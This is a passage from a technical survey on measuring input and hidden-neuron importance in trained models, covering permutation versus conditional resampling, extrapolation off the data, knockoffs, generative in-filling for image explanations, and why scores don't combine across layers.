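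When both inputs are 0.9, the forest predicts about 0.9. Replacing x₂ with 0.1 should leave the prediction the same, because x₂ has no effect on y. But if half the trees now give about 0.9 and the other half about 0.1, the forest's output falls to 0.5, a change of 1.4 standard deviations.

The same averaging would lower the score of x₁. Replacing x₁ with 0.1 also moves the output to 0.5, a change of 0.4, when the true change is 0.8. The averaging therefore can't explain why x₁ and x₂ both rose in the ten-input experiment. As a further explanation, Hooker and Mentch suggest that two inputs that rise and fall together produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. Forests usually understate an input's effect near the ends of its range, where they can only average over points further in, and the extra splits reduce this error for x₁ and x₂. If that is right, part of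 the change in rank comes from the forest understating the other inputs by more, which has little to do with off-distribution points. The average ranks don't show how much each cause contributed.

Neural networks make less systematic errors. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the two-input problem, their predictions varied more from network to network the further a point lay from the data. An error in either direction makes a prediction worse, so this variation adds to an input's apparent importance.

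Larger samples reduce the extra importance given to correlated inputs, but don't always remove it. In another run of the ten-input experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8. They should then tie with x₈, at an average rank of 4 counting from the least important. In small samples, any correlation made x₁ and x₂ look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. Larger samples removed this effect when ρ was low but only reduced it when ρ was high. In the high-ρ case, their average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 observations. A sample of that size would still have, on average, less than one point in the corner described above.

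A Gaussian copula leaves no part of the square empty, so a large enough sample would reach the corners, but many real data sets contain gaps that no sample will fill. For example, no simulated stop event will have a second lepton with more momentum than the first. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives another example, from gamma-ray astronomy. One input describes how concentrated the light in an image is, and its formula uses the image's total brightness, width and length. Shuffling this input alone produces images whose measurements contradict each other.

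### Later simulations, and what counts as the truth

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-input experiment with 2,000 observations and 50 runs, and reproduced only part of the result. At ρ = 0.9, the importance of x₁ and x₂ rose in the random forests, but in the neural networks and linear regressions it stayed close to its value for independent inputs.

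How well the models fitted probably explains this. On new data, the neural networks had a mean squared error of about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they had learned the formula almost perfectly. The forests' error was 0.12. A network that has recovered a weighted sum will also be roughly right in the empty corners. Hooker and Mentch trained their networks with different software, which may have left them further from the formula. A flexible model and correlated inputs make this kind of error possible but don't guarantee it.

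Borgonovo and colleagues still count the marginal results for all three models as wrong, because they define an input's true importance as the average squared change that conditional resampling gives on the exact formula. For x₁, this value falls from 0.167 at ρ = 0 to 0.033 at ρ = 0.9, below the 0.044 of x₇. By this standard, the linear regressions overstate the importance of x₁ by a factor of five. Hooker and Mentch's standard makes the same scores correct, so an input's true importance depends on the standard chosen even when the formula is known.

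The same choice affects the random forest simulations in *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025). In one, six of the eight inputs form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and the other two inputs are independent. Permutation importance ranked the two independent inputs last, and a conditional version ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc conclude that these two really are the most important. But all eight inputs have the same variance and, if the response is again their plain sum, the same coefficient. By that standard, all eight are equally important, so both rankings are wrong.

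Another of their simulations is better evidence of extrapolation. The first two inputs are the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent, since each point lies on a circle. In the forests, the marginal scores for these two were far above the conditional ones. The definitions alone can't produce such a gap, because for the exact sum both kinds of resampling give an average squared change of 1. The gap must come from the forests' predictions off the circle, or from errors in the approximate conditional shuffling. (For an exact sum of just the sine and cosine, the activation differences would be 0.811 with marginal resampling and 0.637 with conditional resampling, so even absolute changes would differ only moderately.)

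Foote and Krizanc also propose a test for whether shuffling an input forces a forest to extrapolate. They measure each altered point's average distance from the training points that share its leaves, the final rectangles of the trees, and compare it with the distance after shuffling a random input that they added before training. The test clearly identified strongly dependent inputs in small simulations, but stopped working as the number of inputs grew into the hundreds, because all distances become similar. It also relies on leaves, which a neural network doesn't have, so a version for neurons would have to use something like the distance to the nearest data points.

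Which models extrapolate badly also depends on the data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to house prices in Boston, with 13 inputs and 506 observations. The worst was a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. Ordinary shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large lots as its most important input, with a score of about 220, or 2.6 times the variance of the prices. For independent inputs, the average squared change can't exceed twice the variance of a model's output. With conditional shuffling, the score fell to 0.72. When Shapley values were computed for one house, the same regression predicted a price of −1,000, although the actual value was 8.8. The random forest, which had done worst in the ten-input experiment, was the least affected here.

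### What carries over to a neuron's score

These studies all measured prediction error rather than activation difference, which is the change in a neuron's output. But both measures use the model's outputs at the same altered points, so any extrapolation is the same.

The two quantities are also close for a model that fits well. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that if a model predicts perfectly, its permutation importance under squared error equals the average squared change in its output. Activation difference takes the absolute value of each change instead of squaring it. Large output errors in the empty corners should therefore raise both scores, though not always by the same proportion.

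Random errors like those of the neural networks would have a smaller effect on an important input. Suppose resampling should change the output by 0.5, but the output off the data has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average squared change rises from 0.25 to 0.29, while the average absolute change stays at 0.50 because overshooting and undershooting nearly cancel. For an input with no real effect, an error in either direction increases the absolute change, so its average rises from 0 to 0.16. Erratic outputs would mostly make unimportant inputs look more important than they are. Systematic errors, such as a forest's averaging of two distant groups of points, don't cancel.

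In the stop networks, fourteen of the inputs to neuron L2N12 had marginal scores of 0.02 or less, so erratic outputs can't have added much to those scores. The high scores could still contain systematic errors. We can't estimate the size of any such errors from simulated regressions, because the networks, the data and the kind of dependence are all different.

### Conditional shuffling

The most direct remedy is to shuffle an input only among data points that are similar in the other inputs. Carolin Strobl and coworkers proposed this for random forests in 2008. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025), the method finds the inputs that are strongly correlated with the one being shuffled, divides their values into bins at the points where the trees already split, and shuffles only within each bin. Narrow bins avoid most of the extrapolation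 when there is one correlated input, but when there are many, the bins have to be wide to contain enough points, so some extrapolation remains.

Foote and Krizanc used a newer implementation of conditional shuffling, which Dries Debeer and Strobl published in 2020. They cite earlier work that found the method effective on data sets of up to about 500 observations but too slow on large ones. A neuron has no split points to define the bins, so anyone applying the method to activation difference would also have to choose the bins.

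Borgonovo and colleagues avoid bins. They convert each input to a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors, add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the result back to the original scale. In the ten-input experiment, this gave almost exactly the conditional values for the linear regressions and neural networks, with more scatter for the forests. The experiment was a favorable test because its data came from a Gaussian copula, which the proof that the method works assumes. The circle in the simulation by Foote and Krizanc breaks this assumption. Sine and cosine are uncorrelated, and neither helps predict the other's average, so shuffling the prediction errors would amount to marginal resampling.

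### Retraining

One can also remove an input, train a new model without it and see how much worse the predictions become. The new model never has to predict far from its training data. Hooker and Mentch compared this with three related methods: shuffling the input and retraining, replacing it with conditional draws and retraining, and replacing it with conditional draws without retraining. In the ten-input experiment, all four ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation, and all ranked x₁ and x₂ lower at ρ = 0.9.

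Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect, because each of the two inputs can stand in for the other. For linear models, they correct the score by dividing it by the share of the input's variance that the other inputs don't predict. The equivalent correction for a conditional activation difference is to divide by the square root of that share, which just gives back the marginal score. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and retrain, much like group resampling.

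The choice of method can matter on real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. The standard permutation score ranked temperature high, but temperature ranked low when they shuffled its values and retrained the forest. Someone choosing inputs by the standard score might have kept temperature instead of the year and ended up with a worse model.

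The recommendations changed between the two versions of the study. The first suggested removing inputs, conditional shuffling, or fitting a simpler model that imitates the original. The second, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, recommends both replacing an input with conditional draws and retraining the model, a combination it calls "essentially the gold standard". It warns that retraining can also mislead, because adding a shuffled input sometimes improves predictions when the signal in the data is weak.

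Retraining requires at least one new model per input. For the three stop networks, with nineteen inputs each, that would mean 57 more training runs. A bigger problem for activation difference is that retraining can't score a hidden neuron, because a new network wouldn't contain L2N12 and might not have a neuron that does the same job.

### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of an input that has the same statistical relations to the other inputs as the original, so replacing an input with its knockoff produces points that follow the data's distribution. The copy is "easy to mistake for the original", as *Power analysis of knockoff filters for correlated designs* (2019) puts it, but it carries no information about the response beyond what the real inputs already give. Knockoffs are difficult to make, and *Panning for Gold* (2016), which extended them to general models, left their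 construction largely open except for Gaussian inputs. It also mentions a powerful alternative that draws each input repeatedly from its conditional distribution, but describes it as too computationally demanding for large problems.

Strong correlation limits how different a knockoff can be from its original. If two Gaussian inputs have a positive correlation ρ and are treated alike, each can be uncorrelated with its own knockoff up to ρ = 0.5. Above that, the correlation between an input and its knockoff must be at least 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9. If it were lower, the altered points would no longer fit the data's distribution.

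For a linear neuron, swapping in such knockoffs would give the full marginal score up to ρ = 0.5, without any off-distribution points. Above 0.5, the score would be multiplied by √(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 0.447, nearly as low as the 0.436 for conditional resampling.

In the Boston data, knockoffs also removed less of the extrapolation than shuffling prediction errors did. Borgonovo and colleagues found that knockoffs lowered the score for zoning only from 220 to 54.

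### Adding up small steps

Zhu and Apley consider the low scores of conditional methods as serious a fault as extrapolation, and propose a score that avoids both. They divide an input's range into short intervals. For each data point in an interval, they move the input from the interval's lower end to its upper end, keep the other inputs fixed and record the change in the output, so no altered point is far from a real one. They then join these changes into curves across the whole range, and the score is essentially the variance of those curves.

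For a weighted sum of inputs with unit variance, each input's score is its squared weight, however correlated the inputs are. The method needs only the data and the fitted function, so it could also score a single neuron's inputs. Zhu and Apley report that its scores agree with marginal scores when the model extrapolates well, and are more reliable when the model doesn't.

Borgonovo and colleagues also ran the ten-input experiment with two other scores built from small steps. One gave values far from their conditional standard and ranked the inputs differently. The other scored x₁ and x₂ the same as x₃, x₄ and x₅ even at ρ = 0.9, which agrees with the coefficients but not with the conditional standard.

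### Judging the model as it is

As with the linear neuron, a defender of marginal resampling can answer that the forest trained on y = x₁ plus noise does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a score of zero for x₂ would misdescribe the forest.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* is compatible with this answer. It treats a score from a trained model as an estimate of the score the same calculation would give on the true function, and the biases it reports are errors in that estimate. It distinguishes this aim from a "model audit", which only summarises how one fitted model behaves. Activation difference is an audit in this sense. It has no true function to estimate, so the score of x₂ in the forest is an accurate measurement.

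Anyone auditing a model still has to choose the points on which to examine it. Zhu and Apley also take the fitted model as given, and write that a score can at most be expected to interpret that model accurately, yet they want scores that stay near the data. Roxlo and Reece studied how their networks separate stops from top quarks, which the networks only ever do on collisions that can happen. The networks do respond to impossible collisions, but that response plays no part in the separation. It is also the part of a network's behaviour most likely to change if the network is retrained, since the predictions of the neural networks in the two-input simulation differed most where they had no data.

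## Image classifiers and patches drawn from their surroundings

The independence approximation is false for photographs. A pixel usually has nearly the same colour as its neighbours, so a value taken from another photograph tends to show up as a speck. Zintgraf and colleagues, whose work Roxlo and Reece cite as a source of their measure, therefore kept the conditional distribution and estimated it from the surrounding pixels. Their method, *prediction difference analysis*, explains a network's response to one image at a time. It builds on Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method, which used marginal resampling.

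### Removing a patch

Suppose a network has classified a photograph as an ostrich, and we want to know how much one small square patch contributed. The calculation has five steps.

1. Place a larger square around the patch, so that the patch has a border of known pixels.
2. Draw a replacement patch from a distribution conditioned on that border.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record its probability for "ostrich".
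4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten probabilities, and average them.
5. Convert the original probability and the average to odds, p/(1 − p), take base-2 logarithms, and subtract the second from the first.

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the patch scores 2. A negative score means the patch was evidence against the class. The patch slides over every position in the image, and each pixel gets the average score of the patches that contained it. These averages form a heat map.

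Conditioning on the border alone assumes that a pixel depends mostly on its immediate surroundings and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. The second assumption allows the same distribution to be used at every position. Zintgraf and colleagues used a multivariate normal distribution, with patches 10 pixels wide inside squares 14 pixels wide. The border then has 96 pixels, or 288 colour values, from which the model predicts the 300 values in the patch.

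Under a normal distribution, the border changes the average replacement but not the spread around it. This is a poor fit for photographs, because replacements in a clear sky vary as much as replacements in a bird's feathers.

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also replaced the whole patch with one from the same position in another image, ignoring the border. This is group resampling of the patch's pixels. The new patch looks natural by itself but rarely matches its surroundings.

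### Why patches and not pixels

Losing one pixel should barely affect a network that receives tens of thousands. Conditional resampling adds a second problem, because the neighbouring pixels nearly determine the pixel's value, so the replacement is almost the same as the original.

A missing pixel is harder to predict from its surroundings when the gap is larger. Consider a single row of pixels whose values are Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours, 0.95² between pixels two apart, and so on. If one pixel is missing, the standard deviation of its value given the others is 23% of its overall standard deviation. For the middle pixel of a gap of nine, it is 50%. A pixel in a real image is easier to predict than one in a single row because it has neighbours in every direction.

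Zintgraf and colleagues tested different patch sizes on AlexNet, an image classifier. To their surprise, replacing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the resulting map was hard to read because the meaning of the positive and negative scores was unclear. Larger patches gave smoother maps, but very large ones blurred them, so the team chose a width of 10 pixels as a compromise.

### Hidden units

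The method also works for a hidden unit, which has an activation instead of a probability. Step 5 then simply subtracts the average activation after replacement from the original activation, which gives the paper's signed version of activation difference.

Keeping the sign of each change affects which patches score high. For a linear unit, the average signed change equals the unit's weights times the gap between the actual patch and the average patch predicted from the border. A patch that matches that average scores zero, even if many other patches would have been plausible there. Averaging absolute changes would give it a positive score, because most of those other patches would have changed the output.

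Many hidden units in an image network belong to *feature maps*, groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. Zintgraf and colleagues computed a heat map for every unit in a feature map and averaged the heat maps. In GoogLeNet, another classifier, the first layer responded to simple features such as edges. One feature map from the middle of the network responded mostly to animals' eyes, and another mostly to the background.

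### What the heat maps show

The main experiments used AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Explaining one image took 20, 30 and 70 minutes respectively on a graphics processor. VGG takes images 224 pixels wide, which contain 46,225 patches of width 10, so drawing ten samples for each patch takes about 460,000 runs of the network. Using more than ten samples made no significant difference.

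Turning these maps into a score like Roxlo and Reece's would require averaging over many images. At that speed, VGG would take about seven weeks to process a thousand images. The average would also mean little, because an ostrich can be anywhere in a photograph and so no position has a fixed meaning. Input number 4 of a stop network, by contrast, always describes the same quantity.

Zintgraf and colleagues compare marginal with conditional sampling using heat maps for an ostrich and a saxophone. The high scores lie closer to the object with conditional sampling, while marginal sampling also gives high scores to parts of the saxophone that are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. They report that conditional maps were generally more specific and use only those for the rest of the paper.

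This evidence is visual, and no measurement shows which maps are more accurate. The examples come from a small set chosen to show a range of behaviour, and an appendix adds 34 randomly chosen images beside gradient maps. A map that highlights only the object isn't necessarily better, because a network can use the background. On a photograph of a balloon, AlexNet's map gave more importance to the sky than the other networks' maps did. If AlexNet does use the sky, a map that highlighted only the balloon would be inaccurate.

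Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans, using a logistic regression that distinguished 70 HIV patients from 70 healthy people with 69.3% accuracy. The assumption that position doesn't matter is doubtful here, because the scans are aligned and each position corresponds to a part of the brain. Conditioning on the rough location as well made the maps slightly easier to interpret. The maps were less scattered than a plot of the regression's weights, but Zintgraf and colleagues don't claim that they are medically valid.

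### Generative models that fill the gap

A multivariate normal distribution can't generate a beak or a wheel, so researchers soon replaced it with *in-fillers*, neural networks trained to fill in missing regions of images. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used one trained on ImageNet.

They search for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's prediction when the in-filler replaces everything else. Each pixel has a probability of being kept, and the search adjusts all these probabilities together instead of scoring patches one at a time. This takes about one minute per image and can select several separate regions.

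Chang and colleagues got mixed results. In one test, the image is cropped to a box around the selected pixels, and scores are better for small boxes in which the classifier still recognises the object. The in-filler scored −0.021, where lower is better, while filling with an average colour, a blur or random colours gave between 0.728 and 0.836. In another test, the box had to match one that people had drawn around the object. The in-filler failed on 57.0% of images, more than any of the simpler fillings and more than a fixed box in the centre, which failed on 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that a few informative pixels needn't cover the whole object. This is fair, but it applies equally to tests that the method wins by selecting the object.

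Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, changed only the filling in three methods to isolate its effect. The first method slides a grey square across the image. The second, LIME, greys out random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the predictions. The third, their simplified version of an existing method, searches for a small region that removes the predicted class when blurred. The table gives their results on ImageNet. Lower is better for both measures. Localisation error is the share of images on which the map's box misses the object, and the deletion score is the average probability left as the highest-scoring pixels are set to zero in turn.

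| Method | Localisation error, original filling | Localisation error, in-filler | Deletion score, original filling | Deletion score, in-filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Blurred region | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

All three methods improved slightly. Simplifying the third method had improved its localisation far more, lowering the error from 29.35% to 24.4% without an in-filler. In preliminary experiments, an in-filler hadn't made the original version's maps more accurate. The sliding square with an in-filler does about as well at localisation as a box around the whole image. The deletion score is flawed because setting pixels to zero creates the kind of off-distribution image that in-filling is meant to avoid.

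Agarwal and Nguyen's most convincing evidence comes from comparing the fillings themselves. When LIME greyed out regions, the network gave about a fifth of the altered images one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With the in-filler, the labels were spread almost evenly. A grey square placed entirely outside the object changed the predicted probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an in-filled square.

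### When the filling restores the evidence

The in-filler can also restore the object that was partly hidden. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, the network recognises a freight car in a photograph with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowers this to 0.391. The in-filler instead completes the car from the part that is still visible, so the probability falls less and the hidden part gets a lower score, even if the network relies on it.

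Conditional activation difference has the same problem: it gives both of two duplicate inputs a score of zero. In images, better in-fillers make this problem worse. Chang and colleagues judge in-fillers partly by how much of the correct class's probability they recover after random pixels are removed. That is reasonable for scattered pixels, which shouldn't determine the class by themselves, but an in-filler that can also restore a missing wheel or wing hides how important that part is to the classifier.

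Zintgraf and colleagues intended this. They wanted a patch to score highly only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict, and they expected better generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels further. This makes sense for measuring what a patch adds to the rest of the image, but not for finding which pixels the network uses. If a network recognises freight cars only by the wheels at the left end, an in-filler could redraw those wheels from the ones at the right end. The left wheels would then score close to zero, even though painting over them would make the network fail.

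A low score can also have a cause unrelated to the in-filler. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed one zebra's head from a photograph of two zebras. AlexNet's probability for "zebra" stayed at 0.9999 because enough stripes remained elsewhere, and filling the gap with noise led to the same conclusion. This is the "1 OR 1" problem, in which hiding either value leaves the answer unchanged, and it arises even when the inputs are independent.

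Gu and Tresp's remedy is to enlarge one patch to the size of a full image and classify it alone. This runs hundreds of times faster than prediction difference analysis. If the patch is enough for the network to answer "zebra", it counts as evidence whatever the other patches contain. This avoids both causes of low scores, but it assumes that the network recognises things at any scale and position. It would also miss patches that matter only in combination, as the product neuron's inputs do.

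Another remedy is removing all the related evidence at once. Agarwal and Nguyen cut whole birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in different ways. A classifier that was right on 92.3% of the originals still named the bird in 26.4% of the blurred images and 13.3% of the greyed ones, because the outline remained visible. The in-filler reduced this to 8.9%. Random noise reduced it to 4.4% but produced unnatural images. As with group resampling, the result describes the whole bird, not its parts.

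The in-filler works badly when it replaces the surroundings instead of the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave it only a bird and used it to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. This is a problem for Chang and colleagues' search, which relies on the same in-filler to replace everything outside a small region.

One can also choose an in-filler that can't restore the evidence. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue, using a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise) trained only on samples without cancer. It replaces a tumour with healthy tissue, even when the tissue at the border looks cancerous. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) applies a similar idea to photographs. It tests heat maps by having Stable Diffusion, a model that draws images from text, repaint the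 highest-scoring regions as the classifier's second choice of class. The test repaints at most half the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. The test also leaves out some classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw.

Neither method does conditional resampling in the strict sense, because healthy tissue isn't a typical continuation of a tumour's edge and a repainted dog isn't a random draw from what might have been there. Their scores measure the effect of a particular substitution, which is often more useful to know, but a different substitution would give different scores.

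### A second model, with its own errors

Marginal resampling needs only the data and the network. Conditional resampling of images needs another model, whose mistakes become part of the score.

In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) found a clear case where Zintgraf and colleagues' normal distribution gave the background a higher score than the object. A VGG network recognised a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird lowered this to 0.19, and replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16, so on the log-odds scale the bird scores about 1.7 and the background 2.0. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the replacements, which looked nothing like a natural background. A distribution whose spread doesn't depend on the bordering pixels would produce this kind of error in a smooth area.

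They trained a neural network to sample an 8-pixel-wide patch given the 24-pixel-wide square around it. Replacing the background then made little difference to the prediction, and the high scores moved to the bird. They also object that the in-filler in Chang and colleagues' work returns a single completion instead of sampling from the possible ones.

We can calculate how such errors affect activation difference for a linear neuron with Gaussian inputs. Suppose the second model predicts the correct mean for the missing input, but its replacements have c times the correct standard deviation. The conditional score is then √((1 + c²)/2) times its correct value. This makes it 29% too low if the model always returns its best guess (c = 0), and 58% too high if the replacements have twice the correct standard deviation (c = 2). Drawing more samples doesn't correct either error.

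The errors are most harmful where the correct score is close to zero. The neurons x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − 8x₂ behave identically when the inputs are copies of each other, and both should give x₁ a conditional score of zero. If the second model's value for x₁ is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores become 0.04 and 0.40. The estimated conditional score then depends on the neuron's behavior away from the data, which conditional resampling was supposed to exclude.

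Recent work has begun to check for this. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find out which ones most affect the descriptions written by models that take both images and text. It warns that a description might change because of the in-filler's habits, or because the in-filler altered something outside the object. Repeating the experiment on 1,306 altered scenes with a very different in-filler gave the same overall result. Compared with people, the models depend more on an object's size and central position, and less on whether the object is a person. This agreement makes an error peculiar to one in-filler less likely, though both could still restore the same evidence.

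The sampling procedure also matters, even with a single trained model. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) studies in-filling for calorimeters, which measure particles' energies, and draws 50 completions for each image. It cites an earlier finding about two common procedures for sampling from a diffusion model, that DDIM produces extreme values more often than DDPM. For a linear neuron, more frequent extreme replacements would raise the total-effect index more than the activation difference.

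## Scoring the neurons of an earlier layer

Roxlo and Reece point out that x, the list of values being resampled, can be the activations in a hidden layer as well as measurements from outside the network. The score then measures how strongly a later neuron depends on each neuron in that layer.

### Resampling in the middle of a network

To score the neurons of an earlier layer, we run the data through the network once and record the layer's activations h₁, h₂, … and the output z of the later neuron. Then we shuffle one hidden neuron's column of activations, rerun only the layers after that layer, and turn the changes in z into a score as before.

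Each of these runs takes less computation than a full forward pass. In the stop networks, the connections up to the second hidden layer account for 78% of the weights, so scoring that layer's 64 neurons takes 64N runs through the remaining 22%. If z is in the next layer, its weighted sum needs no runs, because the average change in the sum is |w_j| times the average distance between two random values of h_j.

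A hidden neuron therefore scores high only if its activation varies over the data and the later layers respond to it. You can't determine either from the size of its weights alone. For example, in a network of leaky ReLUs, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes neither the network's function nor the activation difference.

Roxlo and Reece used the scores to choose which neurons to study. For the 750 GeV stop, they took the neuron with the highest activation difference in each of hidden layers 2, 3 and 5, presumably scored on the network's output. They compared each of these neurons with the stransverse mass m_T2, the missing momentum and the output neuron, using a normalised mutual information that is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 when each determines the other.

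| Top-scoring neuron in | With m_T2 | With missing momentum | With the output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Layer 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Layer 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The top neuron in layer 5, L5N4, resembles m_T2 less than the earlier two do and is closer to the network's final answer. Roxlo and Reece call it the dominant neuron of that layer, but they don't give scores for hidden neurons, so it isn't clear how far ahead of the others it was.

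This ranking is consistent with their remark that they never compare activation differences between neurons. The remark concerns scores for different outputs z, each with its own σ_z. Here the hidden neurons take the place of the inputs, and all the scores are for the same z.

As with inputs, the ranking is most useful when it produces a short list. Roxlo and Reece expect short lists especially in networks with a substantial L1 penalty. The penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so training tends to push a weight to zero or close to it unless the weight reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero scores zero. Often the handful of terms that remain approximate the later neuron fairly well.

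### Two neurons that cancel

Hidden neurons usually depend on each other even when the network's inputs don't, because they compute their activations from the same inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ + 0.5x₂, z = h₁ − h₂.

The variances of h₁ and h₂ are 2 and 1.25, and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/√2.5 ≈ 0.949. For weighted sums of independent inputs with equal variance, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The correlation is zero only if those vectors are perpendicular, which ordinary training does not ensure.

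The output simplifies to z = 0.5x₂, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formulas for a linear neuron with two correlated inputs give the hidden neurons' scores:

| Resampled | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3.19 | 1.01 |
| h₂ | 2.52 | 0.80 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1.128 | 1.128 |

Both hidden neurons consist mostly of x₁, but they affect the output only through their difference, in which x₁ cancels. Marginal resampling combines an h₁ from one data point with an h₂ from another, so x₁ no longer cancels and z varies far more than it does in the data. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, both activations are 2 and z is 0. Replacing h₁ with −1 makes z equal to −3, six standard deviations from its mean. The only inputs that could produce this pair of activations are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −6.

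The high marginal scores correctly show that damage to either neuron alone would be serious. If we fix h₁ at its average of 0, the mean squared error in z is 2, eight times the variance of z. Fixing h₂ instead gives an error of 1.25. But fixing both gives an error of only 0.25, so it does less harm than fixing either one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the two scores were separate contributions.

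An L1 penalty makes this arrangement unlikely. The absolute weights in the example add up to 5.5, while a single hidden neuron that carries only x₂ can produce the same output with a total of 1.41. But the penalty on the stop networks was small, so it may not have removed every such pair. On its own, the top neuron in layer 2 shares information with the output neuron, which suggests that its score doesn't come only from cancellation.

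In a wide layer, conditional resampling can give every neuron a score of zero, so it isn't an easy fix. The first hidden layer of a stop network has 128 neurons but only 19 inputs. A leaky ReLU never maps two different sums to the same activation, so 127 of the activations normally determine all 19 inputs, and therefore the last activation. Resampling that activation conditionally then always returns its original value. (If the L1 penalty removes most of the weights, the inputs may no longer be recoverable.) The fifth layer has 16 neurons, fewer than the number of inputs, so conditional scores there could still be informative.

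### Why scores don't multiply along a path

Multiplying the scores of inputs and hidden neurons along each path and adding up the paths can give badly wrong scores for an earlier layer. In the example, the input x₁ has a marginal score of 0.798 for h₁ and 1.009 for h₂. Multiplying these by the hidden neurons' own scores, 3.19 and 2.52, and adding gives 5.09, although x₁ has no effect on z. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 3.82 instead of 1.128, so it also ranks the two inputs in the wrong order.

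The main cause is the absolute value in the definition. It removes the signs, so the +x₁ on one path can't cancel the −x₁ on the other.

Multiplying scores can also fail on a single path. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let h = x₁ + 10x₂, and let z be 1 if h exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. The score of x₁ for h is about 0.1, and the score of h for z is 1, but x₁ never affects z because it changes h too little to cross the threshold. The score of h for z averages over all changes in h, so it doesn't show which of them came from x₁.

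Multiplying scores across layers gives the wrong result even for a chain of neurons that copy a Gaussian input unchanged. Each copy has a score of 1.128, so the product over ten steps is 3.35, while the true score from start to finish is 1.128. The safe way to score an input on a later neuron is to resample the input itself and run every layer in between.

### Methods that pass credit between layers

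Slopes do combine along paths by the chain rule, which multiplies the signed slopes on each path and adds the results. In the cancellation example, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁ and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for x₂. But slopes are unreliable under saturation, so Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid this problem while keeping the chain rule.

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a chosen reference input. It divides the change in the output among the neurons of a layer so that their contributions add up to the whole change. A neuron's *multiplier* is its contribution divided by its change in activation. Multipliers take the place of slopes and combine across layers in the same way.

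In the saturation example, a hidden neuron h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) feeds an output y = 1 − h. At the reference, i₁ = i₂ = 0, so h is 1 and y is 0. When both inputs are 1, h is 0 and y is 1. The multiplier from h to y is therefore 1/(−1) = −1. The weighted sum 1 − i₁ − i₂ falls from 1 to −1 while h falls only from 1 to 0, so the multiplier from the sum to h is 0.5. Each input enters the sum with a weight of −1, so its multiplier for y is (−1)(0.5)(−1) = 0.5. Each input has changed by 1, so its contribution is also 0.5, even though the slope of y with respect to each input is zero at this point and setting just one input to 0 would leave y unchanged.

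Cancelling paths still caused problems. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). With i₁ = 3, i₂ = 2 and a reference of zero, i₁ contributes 3 along the direct path and −3 through the hidden neuron. These cancel, so i₂ gets all the credit for the output of 2, whereas the Shapley value of each input is 1. DeepLIFT has a second rule for such cases, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to come closer to the Shapley values.

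Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a score for hidden neurons directly. They start from *integrated gradients*, which moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the slopes along the way. The *conductance* of a hidden neuron h is the part of that total that passes through h:

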